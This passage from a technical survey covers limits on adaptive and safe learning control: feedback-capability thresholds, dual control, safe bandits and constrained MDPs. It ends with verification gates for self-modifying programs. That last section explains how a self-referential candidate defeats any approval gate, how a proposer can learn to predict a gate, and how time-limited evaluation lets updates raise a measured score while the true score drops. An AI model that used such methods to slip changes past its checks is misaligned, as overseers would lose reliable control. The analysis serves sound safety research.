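With $L=2$, the states are 0, 1, 2.5, 4.25, 5.63 and 5.56. By then the states have stopped rising and the controller has data nearby, and the next state is 2.69. With $L=3$, the states are 0, 1, 3.5, 9.25, 21.9 and 48.8, and the growth factor approaches 2 per step. The solutions oscillate, and so must turn back, when $r^2 - (L+\tfrac12)r + L = 0$ has complex roots. For slopes above 1, the roots are complex when $L < \tfrac32+\sqrt2$.

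### Why no controller does better

Another controller could easily handle $f(y)=3y+1$. To defeat every controller, Xie and Guo choose $f$ to suit the controller, one value at a time. Suppose the visited states span a range of width $B_t$, and the newest one lies a distance $d$ beyond the rest. The value of $f$ there could be anything within $Ld$ of its value at the nearest visited state. The controller has to act before finding out which value it is, so the possible next states fill an interval of width $2Ld$. At least one end of that interval lies $Ld$ or more from the midpoint of the visited range. If $f$ takes the value that leads there, the range grows by at least $Ld - B_t/2$. Since $d$ is the amount by which the range last grew,

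$$B_{t+1} \ge \left(L+\tfrac12\right)B_t - L\,B_{t-1}.$$

This recurrence also describes the nearest-neighbour controller's worst case, so both halves of the theorem give the same number. Joining the chosen values with straight lines gives one fixed function with slope at most $L$.

By the same inequality, the worst excursion grows steeply well before $L$ reaches the limit. If the first step moves the state by 1, then for $L=2$ and any controller, some $f$ stretches the visited range to at least 5.6. For $L=2.9$, half a per cent below the limit, this lower bound is about $9\times10^{11}$. Both cases count as stable under the theorem. Every causal controller therefore faces a graded tradeoff between uncertainty about the plant and the size of the worst excursion, and making the controller less adaptive doesn't reduce the excursion.

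The controller also needs little memory. The original design stores every past observation, but Yao proves that six observations and five other numbers are enough for every $L$ below the limit. To stay within six, the controller deletes a record when its neighbours are close together compared with the range visited so far. In a simulated power converter, this version kept between two and six records, while an earlier scheme at its finest setting kept 171 to 190. The new version's peak voltage error was comparable to those of two conventional controllers. If adaptivity were measured by stored data, increasing it beyond these few numbers would not widen the range of $L$ that feedback can handle.

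Prior knowledge raises the limit. Suppose the designer knows that $f(-y)=f(y)$, so each observation at $y$ also counts as one at $-y$. The controller can then aim for zero, the recurrence becomes $B_{t+1} = L(B_t - B_{t-1})$, and the critical slope is 4.

### When noise outruns learning

A plant can also be impossible to stabilise when only one number is unknown. Guo considers

$$y_{t+1} = \theta f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1},$$

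where $f$ is known and grows like $y^b$, the multiplier $\theta$ is unknown, and the noise is Gaussian. If $b<4$, a controller based on least-squares estimates stabilises the plant. If $b\ge4$, then under any feedback law the output has a positive probability of diverging faster than exponentially.

Without noise, one observation at a nonzero value of $f$ would reveal $\theta$ exactly. Noise of size 1 leaves an error of about $1/y_t^b$ in the estimate. At the next state, $f$ multiplies that error by $y_{t+1}^b$, so the part of the plant's motion that the controller fails to cancel is roughly

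$$y_{t+2} \approx \left(\frac{y_{t+1}}{y_t}\right)^b.$$

Suppose noise has taken the output from 10 to 100. With $b=3$, the next values are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, so the output is small again. With $b=4$, they are $10^4$, $10^8$ and $10^{16}$. The estimate of $\theta$ improves at every step, but the output grows so fast that the remaining error has a larger effect each time. Taking logarithms turns this formula into the recurrence of the symmetric case above, which is why the critical value is again 4.

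Guo reports that below the limit, when $b<4$, the total squared error beyond the noise grows only like the logarithm of time, so its average over time tends to zero. A conservation law between adaptivity and safety would imply that this average stays above zero.

### Other kinds of ignorance lower the limit

How much uncertainty a learning controller can stabilise depends on how strongly the unknown quantity affects the plant's behaviour. *An Impossibility Theorem on Feedback Based on Stochastic Embedding* (Li and Guo, 2008) extends the impossibility result to parameters that enter the plant nonlinearly. In that case, the criterion depends on how fast the plant's sensitivity to the parameter grows with the output.

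The limit on the leading exponent falls when several unknown coefficients multiply different powers of $y$. Guo notes that for any leading exponent above 1, enough unknown coefficients make stabilisation impossible in general. This is why the Xie–Guo theorem restricts $f$ to roughly linear growth.

The controller may also not know how strongly or in which direction its action affects the plant. *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, 2026) proves that the critical exponent is then 3 instead of 4, and gives an exact criterion for several unknown coefficients. The controller in the proof learns by sending pulses through the plant. The pulses become rarer over time, so the average squared output still falls to the lowest value any controller can reach. But they also grow without bound, so a controller that is optimal on average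 repeatedly exceeds any fixed safety limit.

Liu (2026) shows in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* that the critical value drops to $3\sqrt3/2$, about 2.6, if the exponent $b$ is unknown too. Errors in the exponent and the coefficient can cancel at any single output, so the controller has to compare outputs of different sizes. The critical value stays at 4 if the exponent belongs to a known finite list. So some controller stabilises the plant if the designer knows that $b$ is either 3 or 3.001, but none does if $b$ may lie anywhere between those values. Such a small change in what the designer knows would hardly matter if the critical value reflected a smooth trade-off between two quantities.

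### Sampling, history and dimension

Slow sampling also limits how much uncertainty a learning controller can stabilise. For the class of continuous plants $dx/dt = f(x)+u$ with $|f(x)|\le L|x|+c$, Guo considers controllers that read the state every $h$ seconds and hold their action constant between readings. Guo reports that no such controller can stabilise the whole class if $Lh > 7.53$, but some controller can if $Lh < \log 4 \approx 1.39$. For $L=1$ per second, reading the state every 1.3 seconds is enough and every 7.6 seconds is too slow. Guo left the gap between the two bounds open. A faster computer avoids this limit if the sensors and actuators are also fast enough.

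Plants that depend on more of their own past are harder to stabilise. If $f$ depends on the last $p$ outputs, Guo's condition for impossibility is

$$L+\tfrac12 \ \ge\ \left(1+\tfrac1p\right)(pL)^{1/(p+1)},$$

for slopes above 1. With $p=1$ this gives the Xie–Guo constant. With $p=2$ stabilisation becomes impossible from about $L=1.8$, and with $p=3$ from about 1.4. Guo did not establish whether every smaller slope is manageable.

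The original theorem covers a single state variable. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extends it to $d$ variables that all influence one another. In every dimension there is a sharp threshold on the slope of $f$, and at or above it every controller fails for some $f$, even without disturbances. The threshold never rises with $d$. It is at least 1.4 for two variables, below 1.141 for a hundred, and behaves like $1 + (\log d)/(2d)$ for large $d$. A fixed linear gain can stabilise slopes below 1 in any dimension, so the advantage of learning almost disappears when there are many variables and $f$ may be any function with the given slope. New states can then lie far from all earlier ones in too many directions for past data to help much.

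Learning is also less useful when the plant keeps changing. Guo describes a plant whose coefficient switches between two hidden values, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with probability $p$ at each step. Feedback can stabilise it only if $(a_2-a_1)^2\,p(1-p) < 1$. With $p=\tfrac12$ the values must differ by less than 2, but with $p=0.01$ they can differ by up to about 10, because what the controller learns stays true for longer.

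### What the guarantee leaves out

All these limits are thresholds set by a worst-case plant. A real machine rarely has the one $f$ that its controller cannot stabilise, and knowledge of its physics can rule out most of the dangerous candidates. Below the limit, the theorems show only that some control law succeeds, so a particular adaptive algorithm may still fail. They also assume controls of unlimited strength, which no real plant has.

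Boundedness is also a weak form of safety. Adding a constant to $f$ leaves its norm unchanged, so $f$ could equal a million at the starting point, and the first step could move the output a million units before the controller has learned anything. No causal controller can guarantee that the output will stay below a chosen level for every plant in the class, even when $L$ is close to zero. To guarantee a speed limit or a minimum distance, the designer needs to know something about $f$ in advance, at least near the starting point.

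## The cost of staying safe while learning

A designer with some prior knowledge of the plant may be able to identify actions that are safe whichever model is true. A controller can start with those actions and learn from the results. But the most valuable actions are often not among them, and data from the known safe actions may never show whether the others are safe.

### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum pointed out that an action on an uncertain system both steers the system and reveals how it works. He called control that accounts for both effects dual control. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that ordinary adaptive control uses only past observations, while a dual controller also considers future ones. Such a controller may accept a worse result now to learn something useful for later. Machine-learning researchers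 call this problem the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) also links dual control to this trade-off.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the two components of dual control as probing and caution, and caution can starve learning. Take the plant $y_{t+1} = y_t + b\,u_t + w_{t+1}$, where $w$ is noise and the controller has an estimate $\hat b$ of $b$ with variance $P$. The action that minimises the expected square of the next output is

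$$u_t = -\frac{\hat b}{\hat b^2 + P}\,y_t.$$

With $\hat b = 1$ and no uncertainty, the controller cancels the whole deviation, but with $P = 9$ it applies only a tenth of that correction. The information that one step yields about $b$ is proportional to $u_t^2$, so the cautious action yields a hundredth as much. $P$ then hardly falls, and the next action is almost as cautious. A few large actions would resolve the uncertainty, but a controller that optimizes only one step ahead does not take them, because their benefit comes later.

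Probing is useless in some problems. Bar-Shalom and Tse proved that for a linear plant with quadratic costs, treating the current estimates as correct (certainty equivalence) is optimal exactly when the controller's actions cannot change the accuracy of those estimates. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) gives a case where this condition fails because the sensor is more accurate in some states than in others. The condition also fails in the example above, because larger actions make $\hat b$ more accurate.

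### The price of learning without a safety constraint

In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, Simchowitz and Foster (2020) calculated how much performance a learner loses by probing when nothing restricts it. LQR stands for linear-quadratic regulator, a controller for a linear plant with quadratic costs. The learner doesn't know the plant's matrices, and its regret is its cost in excess of that of the best linear controller for the true plant. They prove that for almost any plant and every algorithm, there is a nearby plant on which the algorithm's regret over $T$ steps is at least of order $\sqrt T$. Certainty equivalence with random noise added to the actions achieves this rate.

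The regret can't be smaller because the data collected under good control lack information that the learner needs. Suppose the plant is $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_{t+1}$ and the best rule is $u_t = -0.7\,x_t$, which halves each deviation. If the plant were $x_{t+1} = 1.34\,x_t + 1.2\,u_t + w_{t+1}$, the same rule would halve each deviation too. A learner that uses only this rule can't tell the two plants apart, however much data it collects, although their best gains differ.

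To tell them apart, the learner can add random noise of variance $v$ to its actions. Up to constant factors, the noise adds $vT$ to the loss over the run and reduces the squared error of the estimates to $1/(vT)$. Imperfect estimates add a loss at each step proportional to their squared error, which totals about $1/v$ over the run. The two losses balance at $v = 1/\sqrt T$, where each is about $\sqrt T$.

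This result measures only the loss caused by learning, because the plant has no limit that the added noise could break. The average loss per step still shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

### Evidence has to come before commitment

Saligrama adds a safety constraint that applies throughout learning. The constraint, called uniform chance safety, is a uniform guarantee that the probability of any violation during the run is at most $\eta$. Saligrama measures performance by oracle regret, with an oracle that has to be safe only in the true model:

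$$R_T(\pi;\theta) = J_T^\star(\theta) - J_T(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\theta$ the true model, $J_T$ the policy's expected reward and $J_T^\star$ the oracle's.

Many earlier analyses assume persistent excitation, meaning that the controller's input stays varied enough to identify every unknown parameter. Under this assumption, safety reduces long-run performance only slightly. Saligrama cites Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), who achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ on a safety-constrained version of the linear problem. Saligrama asks whether the safety constraint allows the learner to gather such varied data at all.

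The argument compares a target model $\theta$, in which some bold way of operating is safe and valuable, with an alternative $\theta'$, in which it leads to a violation. Commitment is the first action after which no safe continuation exists under $\theta'$. For example, a lorry driver who starts down a long hill at speed has committed to the brakes being good, because if they are bad, the driver will find out too late to stop safely.

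Precommitment information, $I$, is therefore the most evidence that a uniformly safe learner can collect before it commits. The record includes the committing action but not the observation it produces. Saligrama measures the evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two models when the target is true. The unit is the nat, and $\log k$ nats correspond to a likelihood ratio of $k$ to one. The learner uses the same rule under both models, so its choices cancel from the ratio and only its sensor readings contribute.

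The last quantity, the noncommitment regret profile $\mathcal G_T(q)$, measures the reward lost by not committing. It is the smallest regret in the target model among all uniformly safe policies whose probability of not committing is at least $q$.

### The proof

Let $p$ be the probability that the learner never commits when the target is true, and $p'$ the same probability when the alternative is true. If commitment under the alternative always ends in a violation, the safety guarantee requires $p' \ge 1-\eta$.

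Anyone who has the record can see whether the learner committed. The data-processing inequality states that no summary of a record can separate two models better than the full record does. Applied to this yes-or-no summary, it gives

$$p\log\frac{p}{p'} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p'} \ \le\ I.$$

When $\eta$ is tiny, $p'$ is almost 1 and the second term becomes large unless $p$ is also close to 1. A learner that almost never commits in the dangerous world, and has little evidence about which world it is in, must therefore usually fail to commit in the safe world as well. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this into a simpler but weaker bound, $p \ge \tfrac12 e^{-I} - \eta$. Since the profile never decreases as $q$ grows, it follows that

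$$R_T(\pi;\theta)\ \ge\ \mathcal G_T\!\left(\tfrac12 e^{-I} - \eta\right)$$

whenever the argument on the right is positive.

The proof covers every causal controller that meets the safety guarantee, whatever its learning algorithm, and doesn't require a linear plant or Gaussian noise. To apply it, an engineer still has to work out $I$ and the profile for each system.

### A device that may be worn

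Saligrama's simplest example is a device with a limited thermal margin. At each step the controller chooses a command $u_t$ between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of $u_t$. The margin starts at 2 and evolves as

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \theta u_t^2.$$

A healthy device has $\theta = 0$ and never heats up, while a worn device has $\theta = 1$ and a margin that must not fall below zero. The controller cannot measure the margin, only $y_t = \theta u_t + \xi_t$, where the noise $\xi_t$ has standard deviation 1. The run lasts $T = 1{,}000$ steps, and the permitted risk is $1/T^2$, or one in a million.

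An oracle that knows the device is healthy uses full power throughout and earns 1,000. A controller that has to protect a worn device must keep the sum of $u_t^2$ at or below 2. It does best by using the same command, about 0.045, at every step, which earns about 45, or about 955 less than the oracle.

To exceed the worn device's budget at a risk of one in a million, the learner needs about $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats of evidence. A reading taken at command $u$ supplies $u^2/2$ nats and uses $u^2$ units of a worn device's margin. Each unit of margin therefore yields half a nat, and the learner can gather at most 1 nat before it commits to exceeding the budget. Two steps at full power and a thousand tiny commands both reach this maximum. Waiting longer doesn't help, because with a million steps and the same risk rule, the learner needs 27.6 nats and can still gather only 1.

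The simple form of the bound then gives

$$R_T \ \ge\ 955\left(\tfrac12 e^{-1} - 10^{-6}\right) - 0.001 \ \approx\ 176,$$

where the small term subtracted at the end allows for the reward from runs that violate the limit. Every uniformly safe learner therefore loses at least about 176 of the 1,000 units available on a healthy device.

The true loss is much larger. Solving the data-processing inequality numerically, without the Bretagnolle–Huber step, raises the bound to about 864. Because the noise is Gaussian, the best possible test can also be calculated directly. After two readings at full power, the sum of the readings averages 0 on a healthy device and 2 on a worn one. To wrongly clear a worn device only once in a million times, a test must clear a device only when the sum is below about −4.7, which happens on a healthy device about four times in ten thousand. The lowest possible loss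 is therefore close to 955, the loss of a controller that always stays within the worn device's budget.

The same calculation shows that a stricter guarantee limits adaptation more. The highest possible chance of clearing a healthy device is 0.04% when the permitted risk is one in a million, about 1% when it is one in ten thousand, and about 18% when it is one in a hundred. Raising the margin to 30 while keeping the risk at one in a million increases the chance to about 77%.

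If adaptivity is measured as the chance of switching to full power on a healthy device, then on this device a stricter safety guarantee reduces adaptivity by a calculable amount for every causal controller. This fits the definition of a conservation law between adaptivity and safety. But the law depends on the plant, and it holds here because the informative actions use up a margin that never recovers.

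The loss also depends on how much the oracle can gain. If the better device wears a quarter as fast as the worn one, its oracle earns about 89 units and the cautious controller 45. Both amounts grow as $\sqrt T$, so the loss per step approaches zero in a long run, even though the learner forfeits a fixed share of the oracle's advantage. But if $\theta$ can take any value from zero upwards, Saligrama's simple bound approaches half of the total reward in a long run. Slight wear is almost impossible to distinguish from none, yet it still rules out running at full power indefinitely.

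A second example is closer to ordinary control. A regulator can correct its state through two channels, one of which draws on a hidden security margin, but which one is unknown. The regulator measures its state perfectly but gets only a noisy signal of the effect on the margin. Saligrama proves that its average cost per step stays above the oracle's by a fixed amount, however long it runs. In the version where the margin falls with the square of the action, reversing the action doesn't restore the margin.

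### Safe experiments that can be repeated

The obstruction disappears if the learner can repeat a safe and informative experiment without using anything up. In Saligrama's example, a car starts each run at distance 1 from a wall. The controller chooses the initial speed, which is also the reward, and then brakes fully. It knows only that the braking strength $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1.5. The true value is 1. A controller that assumes the weakest brakes drives at speed 1.00, while the oracle, which knows $\theta$, drives at 1.41. Each stop gives a noisy measurement of the deceleration, and the car then returns to the start.

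The learner estimates $\theta$, subtracts a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and chooses the speed that would be safe if $\theta$ equalled the result. With noise of 0.3, keeping the risk of a violation in a single run to one in a million requires a margin of about 0.14 after 100 runs and 0.014 after 10,000, which reduces the speed by about 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. Saligrama's actual policy uses a slightly wider margin that covers all the runs together. Its total regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the average loss tends to zero while the uniform guarantee holds.

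Certainty equivalence, which was optimal in Simchowitz and Foster's setting, is unsafe here. If the controller picks its speed from the average reading alone, it overestimates how well the brakes work half the time. More data makes the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. By the eleventh run, the chance that the car has hit the wall at least once is about 82%.

Saligrama's recovery theorem covers only a narrow class of problems, those with a single unknown number, a known cautious direction, and a reset after each experiment. Plentiful evidence is not enough in general, because a controller may identify the true model and still have no safe route to the better way of operating.

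Small changes to the thermal device can also remove the obstruction. If the margin recovers by 0.1 per step, a learner can collect the required 13.8 nats in about 256 steps on average and use full power afterwards. The obstruction also disappears if the controller can measure the margin itself, again with noise of 1. A single command at full power lowers a worn device's margin from 2 to 1 and leaves a healthy one at 2. This difference persists, so each later reading adds half a nat, and about 28 readings provide the 13.8 nats with no further heating.

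A learner with limited evidence may still adapt partly. Saligrama simulates a system with eight components, one of them faulty. The controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds before it must act, and then divides its output and its protection among the remaining suspects. Protecting all eight components earns 0.16 per round over the whole run, and an oracle earns 1. The learner that discards suspects only on strong evidence earns 0.39. It identifies the faulty component in about 11% of trials and narrows the list in most of the others. The probability that it discards the faulty component is at most one in a million.

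### Paying for information with violations

Saligrama's theorem also doesn't apply if the designer replaces the uniform guarantee with a budget of violations. On the thermal device, 28 steps at full power would supply 14 nats. A healthy device would lose almost nothing, but a worn one would overshoot its limit by 26 units. That overshoot may be acceptable if crossing the limit only shortens the device's life, but not if it starts a fire.

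Research on safe bandits shows what a learner can gain from such a budget. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. In the safe version, each action also has an unknown average risk, and the learner should choose an action whose average risk is below a threshold in every round. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives the example of drug trials, where each patient should receive a safe dose.

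They prove that, for every algorithm, some problem makes either the lost reward or the total violation at least of order $\sqrt T$. In their construction, the reward equals the dose $x$, and the side effect $ax$ must not exceed 0.25. Suppose $a$ is either 0.45 or 0.55. The best dose is then about 0.56 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so a dose of 0.505 is too weak in the first and unsafe in the second. With noise of size 1, telling the cases apart takes on the order of 100 rounds, the inverse square of the gap between the two values of $a$. During those rounds, the learner must give up reward in one case or violate the limit in the other. If the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, the learner cannot reliably tell the cases apart in $T$ rounds. It loses about $1/\sqrt T$ per round, for a total of about $T \times 1/\sqrt T = \sqrt T$.

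The regret in this bound comes from not knowing the safety limit, since a learner that knew the limit in these problems could have regret of order $(\log T)^2$. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama show that, under a mild condition, an algorithm willing to try any dose that might be safe also achieves this order of regret, while its total violation grows at most like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $(\log T)^2$ is about 190, ignoring constants. If violations smaller than some fixed tolerance don't count, regret and total violation are both of order $(\log T)^2$.

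With a finite list of actions, the learner has to decide which ones are safe but doesn't have to locate a boundary precisely. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) achieves regret that grows only as the logarithm of $T$ in this setting, with a similarly small number of unsafe choices.

Algorithms that allow no violations usually start from an action known to be safe. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) describes one that mixes this baseline with random exploratory actions, keeping the mixture inside the limit, and has regret of at most order $\sqrt T\log T$. How far it can explore depends on the slack around the baseline. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, prove an upper bound on regret of order

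$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\tau - c_0},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the dimension of the actions, $\tau$ the cost threshold and $c_0$ the cost of the known safe action. With $\tau = 0.5$, a safe action that costs 0.4 makes the bound four times as large as one that costs 0.1. According to Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, Pacchiano and colleagues also showed that regret must grow in this way as the safe region shrinks. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) describes the same effect for a different algorithm, whose opening phase of safe exploration gets longer as its own measure of slack, the safety gap, gets smaller.

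Some of these results guarantee a weaker form of safety than others. Pacchiano and colleagues constrain the average cost of a randomised policy, so the policy may sometimes choose a dangerous action if it chooses low-cost ones often enough. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) covers both this version and one in which the constraint must hold with high probability. In *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025), the comparison policy obeys the same constraint as the learner in every round, so regret again measures what the learner loses by not knowing the model.

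Each round of a safe bandit problem starts fresh, so the learner avoids the permanent loss per step that Saligrama proves for the thermal device. A cautious dose today doesn't reduce the margin available for tomorrow's patient, so the learner can repeat safe experiments, as the braking car can.

### Zero violation and small violation

Many problems do have a state that carries over from one step to the next. Researchers often model them as constrained Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the learner's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The learner maximises one expected total while keeping another expected total above a threshold. Constraining an expected total is the weakest kind of safety constraint described earlier.

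Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two requirements on the policy that the learner finally delivers. Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, $\varepsilon$ the permitted loss of reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the policy may miss the threshold by $\varepsilon$, then up to logarithmic factors the learner needs about

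$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, as many as it would need without any constraint. If the policy may not miss the threshold at all, it needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the amount by which the safest policy clears the threshold. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

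The ratio of the two sample counts is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible $\zeta$ is 100, and at that value the strict requirement needs no extra samples, up to constants. At $\zeta = 10$ it multiplies the number of samples by about 100, and at $\zeta = 1$ by about 10,000.

The learner needs the extra samples for precision near the threshold. To be sure of meeting the true constraint, it aims for a slightly stricter one, which leaves a buffer. When few policies are safe, even a small buffer can exclude the best of them and greatly reduce reward. The buffer therefore has to shrink to about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and the estimates have to be equally accurate. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, halving the buffer requires four times as much data.

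This result gives the number of samples needed to make the finished policy safe, but it doesn't account for harm done during learning. Vaswani and colleagues give the learner a simulator that can sample any action in any state, so a disastrous trial harms nobody. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends both rates to a learner that must act in the real environment, with the episode length $H$ replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$. Its guarantee limits the total violation during learning but doesn't rule violations out.

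## Proofs about approving a system's changes to itself

The learners in the last section changed their estimates and actions but kept the same learning rule. A system that can rewrite its own code can change that rule too, so its safety depends on the gate that accepts or rejects each change. A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad change, and complete if it never rejects a good one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. If no gate can have both, a designer who insists on soundness has to give up some good changes, and how much this matters depends on how many are lost.

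### Why no gate is both sound and complete

Moser and colleagues represent the current agent as a program $p$ and its proposed replacement as $q$. Every program has a score $J$, and $q$ is a good change if $J(q) > J(p)$. All other changes count as bad, including harmless ones that achieve nothing. In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate $V(p,q)$ outputs 1 to accept $q$ and 0 to refuse it, and it must always halt.

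Suppose that some gate $V$ is both sound and complete, and let $p$ be a program that just outputs 0. Now write a program $q$ that contains a copy of the gate and, on input 0, outputs the opposite of the gate's verdict on $q$ itself:

$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q).$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and scores no better than $p$, so the gate has accepted a bad change. If the gate refuses $q$, then $q$ outputs 1, so the gate has refused a good change. The program $q$ needs its own code to compute $V(p,q)$, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to themselves, guarantees that such a $q$ exists.

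The proof assumes that the gate always halts. A gate for this score that did not have to halt could run $q$ and accept it once it outputs 1. It would never accept a bad replacement for $p$ and would eventually accept every good one, but it would run forever on some bad candidates. Given the $q$ above, it would run $q$, which would run the gate, which would run $q$ again, and neither would ever output anything. An engineer who stops waiting after an hour is in effect refusing the candidate, and will sometimes refuse a good program that is just slow.

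Waiting helps even less with many safety properties, such as never deleting a database. A long enough test may reveal a violation, but no test can confirm that one will never happen. Approval therefore requires a proof about the program's code.

### Rice's theorem and gates that toss coins

By Rice's theorem (1953), if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. For a fixed $p$, "scores higher than $p$" is such a property of $q$. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's.

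An apparently easier task is also provably impossible. A searcher receives a stream of proposals, may read the code that generates them, and only has to return one improvement if there is one. To defeat it, the generator first proposes a program that outputs 0 if the searcher would choose it and 1 otherwise. Every later proposal is a copy of $p$, which is not an improvement. The searcher therefore either chooses the first program, which makes that program a bad change, or misses the only improvement.

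Adding randomness to the gate doesn't get around the theorem. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. A deterministic program could run the gate on every possible sequence of tosses, add up the probabilities of the sequences on which it accepts, and accept if the total is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate that defeats it harder to find, but that candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is no longer just a program, so whether the person would judge any better remains open.

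These results concern the worst case over all possible programs. Engineers have proved particular programs correct despite Rice's theorem, and a gate that handles only a restricted kind of update may be able to correctly approve or reject every update of that kind.

### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

Moser and colleagues recover both properties for a score with a time limit. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and the searcher examines at most $B$ proposals, with a limit on the time spent generating each one. The searcher can therefore try every proposal in a finite time, and it finds an improvement in this score whenever there is one.

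The self-referential trick fails because the search can take longer than the programs it tests are allowed to run. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $B = 10$, the search can take about 10,000 steps. A candidate that runs the whole search cannot finish in 1,000 steps, so it scores 0.

The time limit can also let repeated self-updates raise the measured score while lowering the true score. Suppose an agent solves all ten tasks in a benchmark but is too slow on each of them, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. After the first update, it answers task 1 instantly, gets task 10 wrong, and still solves the other eight too slowly. The measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. Four more updates of this kind bring both scores to 5. A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all five updates.

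Each update in this example loses a correct answer that the gate's evaluation was too short to detect, even though nobody is trying to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these evaluations.

### Refusing some improvements is compatible with improving forever

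A designer can also keep soundness and give up completeness. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that requiring such a proof rules out infinitely many improvements, because no fixed proof system can prove them all.

A gate that misses infinitely many improvements can still accept infinitely many others. Suppose an agent answers multiplication questions from a table, and its gate accepts a new version only if it adds one correct entry to the table. The gate always halts and never accepts a bad change. It rejects every other kind of improvement, including a program that can multiply any two numbers, but the agent can still keep improving forever. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect gate but doesn't limit how much a system with a sound gate can improve.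 A conservation law would have to specify how much improvement a system must give up to reach a given level of safety.

### Scrivens's bound on total risk

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that proposes a change to its parameters at every step $n$. A gate accepts the change with probability $\delta_n$ if it is unsafe and $g_n$ if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the $\delta_n$ to be finite, so that the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and the sum of the $g_n$ to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting safe ones.

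The gates in question are classifiers, which take some measurements of each change and accept or refuse it on that basis. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of these measurements for safe and unsafe changes, and let $A$ be the set of measurements that the gate accepts. The likelihood ratio $\ell = dP^+/dP^-$ gives how much more often safe changes produce a measurement than unsafe ones do. Then

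$$g = \int_A \ell \, dP^- \ \le\ \left(\int \ell^{\alpha}\, dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha} \left(\int_A dP^-\right)^{1-1/\alpha} = C\,\delta^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

for any $\alpha > 1$ that makes the first integral finite. The inequality in the middle is Hölder's, and the last integral is $\delta$ itself. The constant $C$ depends on how much the two distributions overlap, but not on the gate. A gate that almost never accepts an unsafe change must therefore accept few safe ones.

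Suppose the measurement is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and with mean 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones. The separation, which is the distance between the means in standard deviations, is then 1. Taking $\alpha = 3$ gives $g \le e\,\delta^{2/3}$. If the risk shrinks as $\delta_n = 1/n^2$, then $g_n$ is at most $e/n^{4/3}$, and the sum of $g_n$ over all $n$ is less than 10. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, however long the system ran.

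The argument works whenever the risk shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, provided the overlap constant is finite for large enough $\alpha$. It fails if the risk shrinks more slowly, as in $\delta_n = 1/(n (\ln n)^2)$, where the total risk is still finite but the bounds on $g_n$ add up to infinity. Scrivens concedes that the best classifier may then satisfy both requirements. In the bell-curve example it does, because $g_n/\delta_n$ grows faster than any power of $\ln n$. So finite total risk does not always force the number of accepted improvements to be finite.

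### One million proposals

Scrivens's second theorem avoids this exception by fixing the number of proposals $N$ and the total risk $B$ in advance. The best plan is to divide the risk equally among the proposals. With bell-curve measurements and separation $\Delta$, the sum of the $g_n$ is then at most

$$U^* = N\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $x$.

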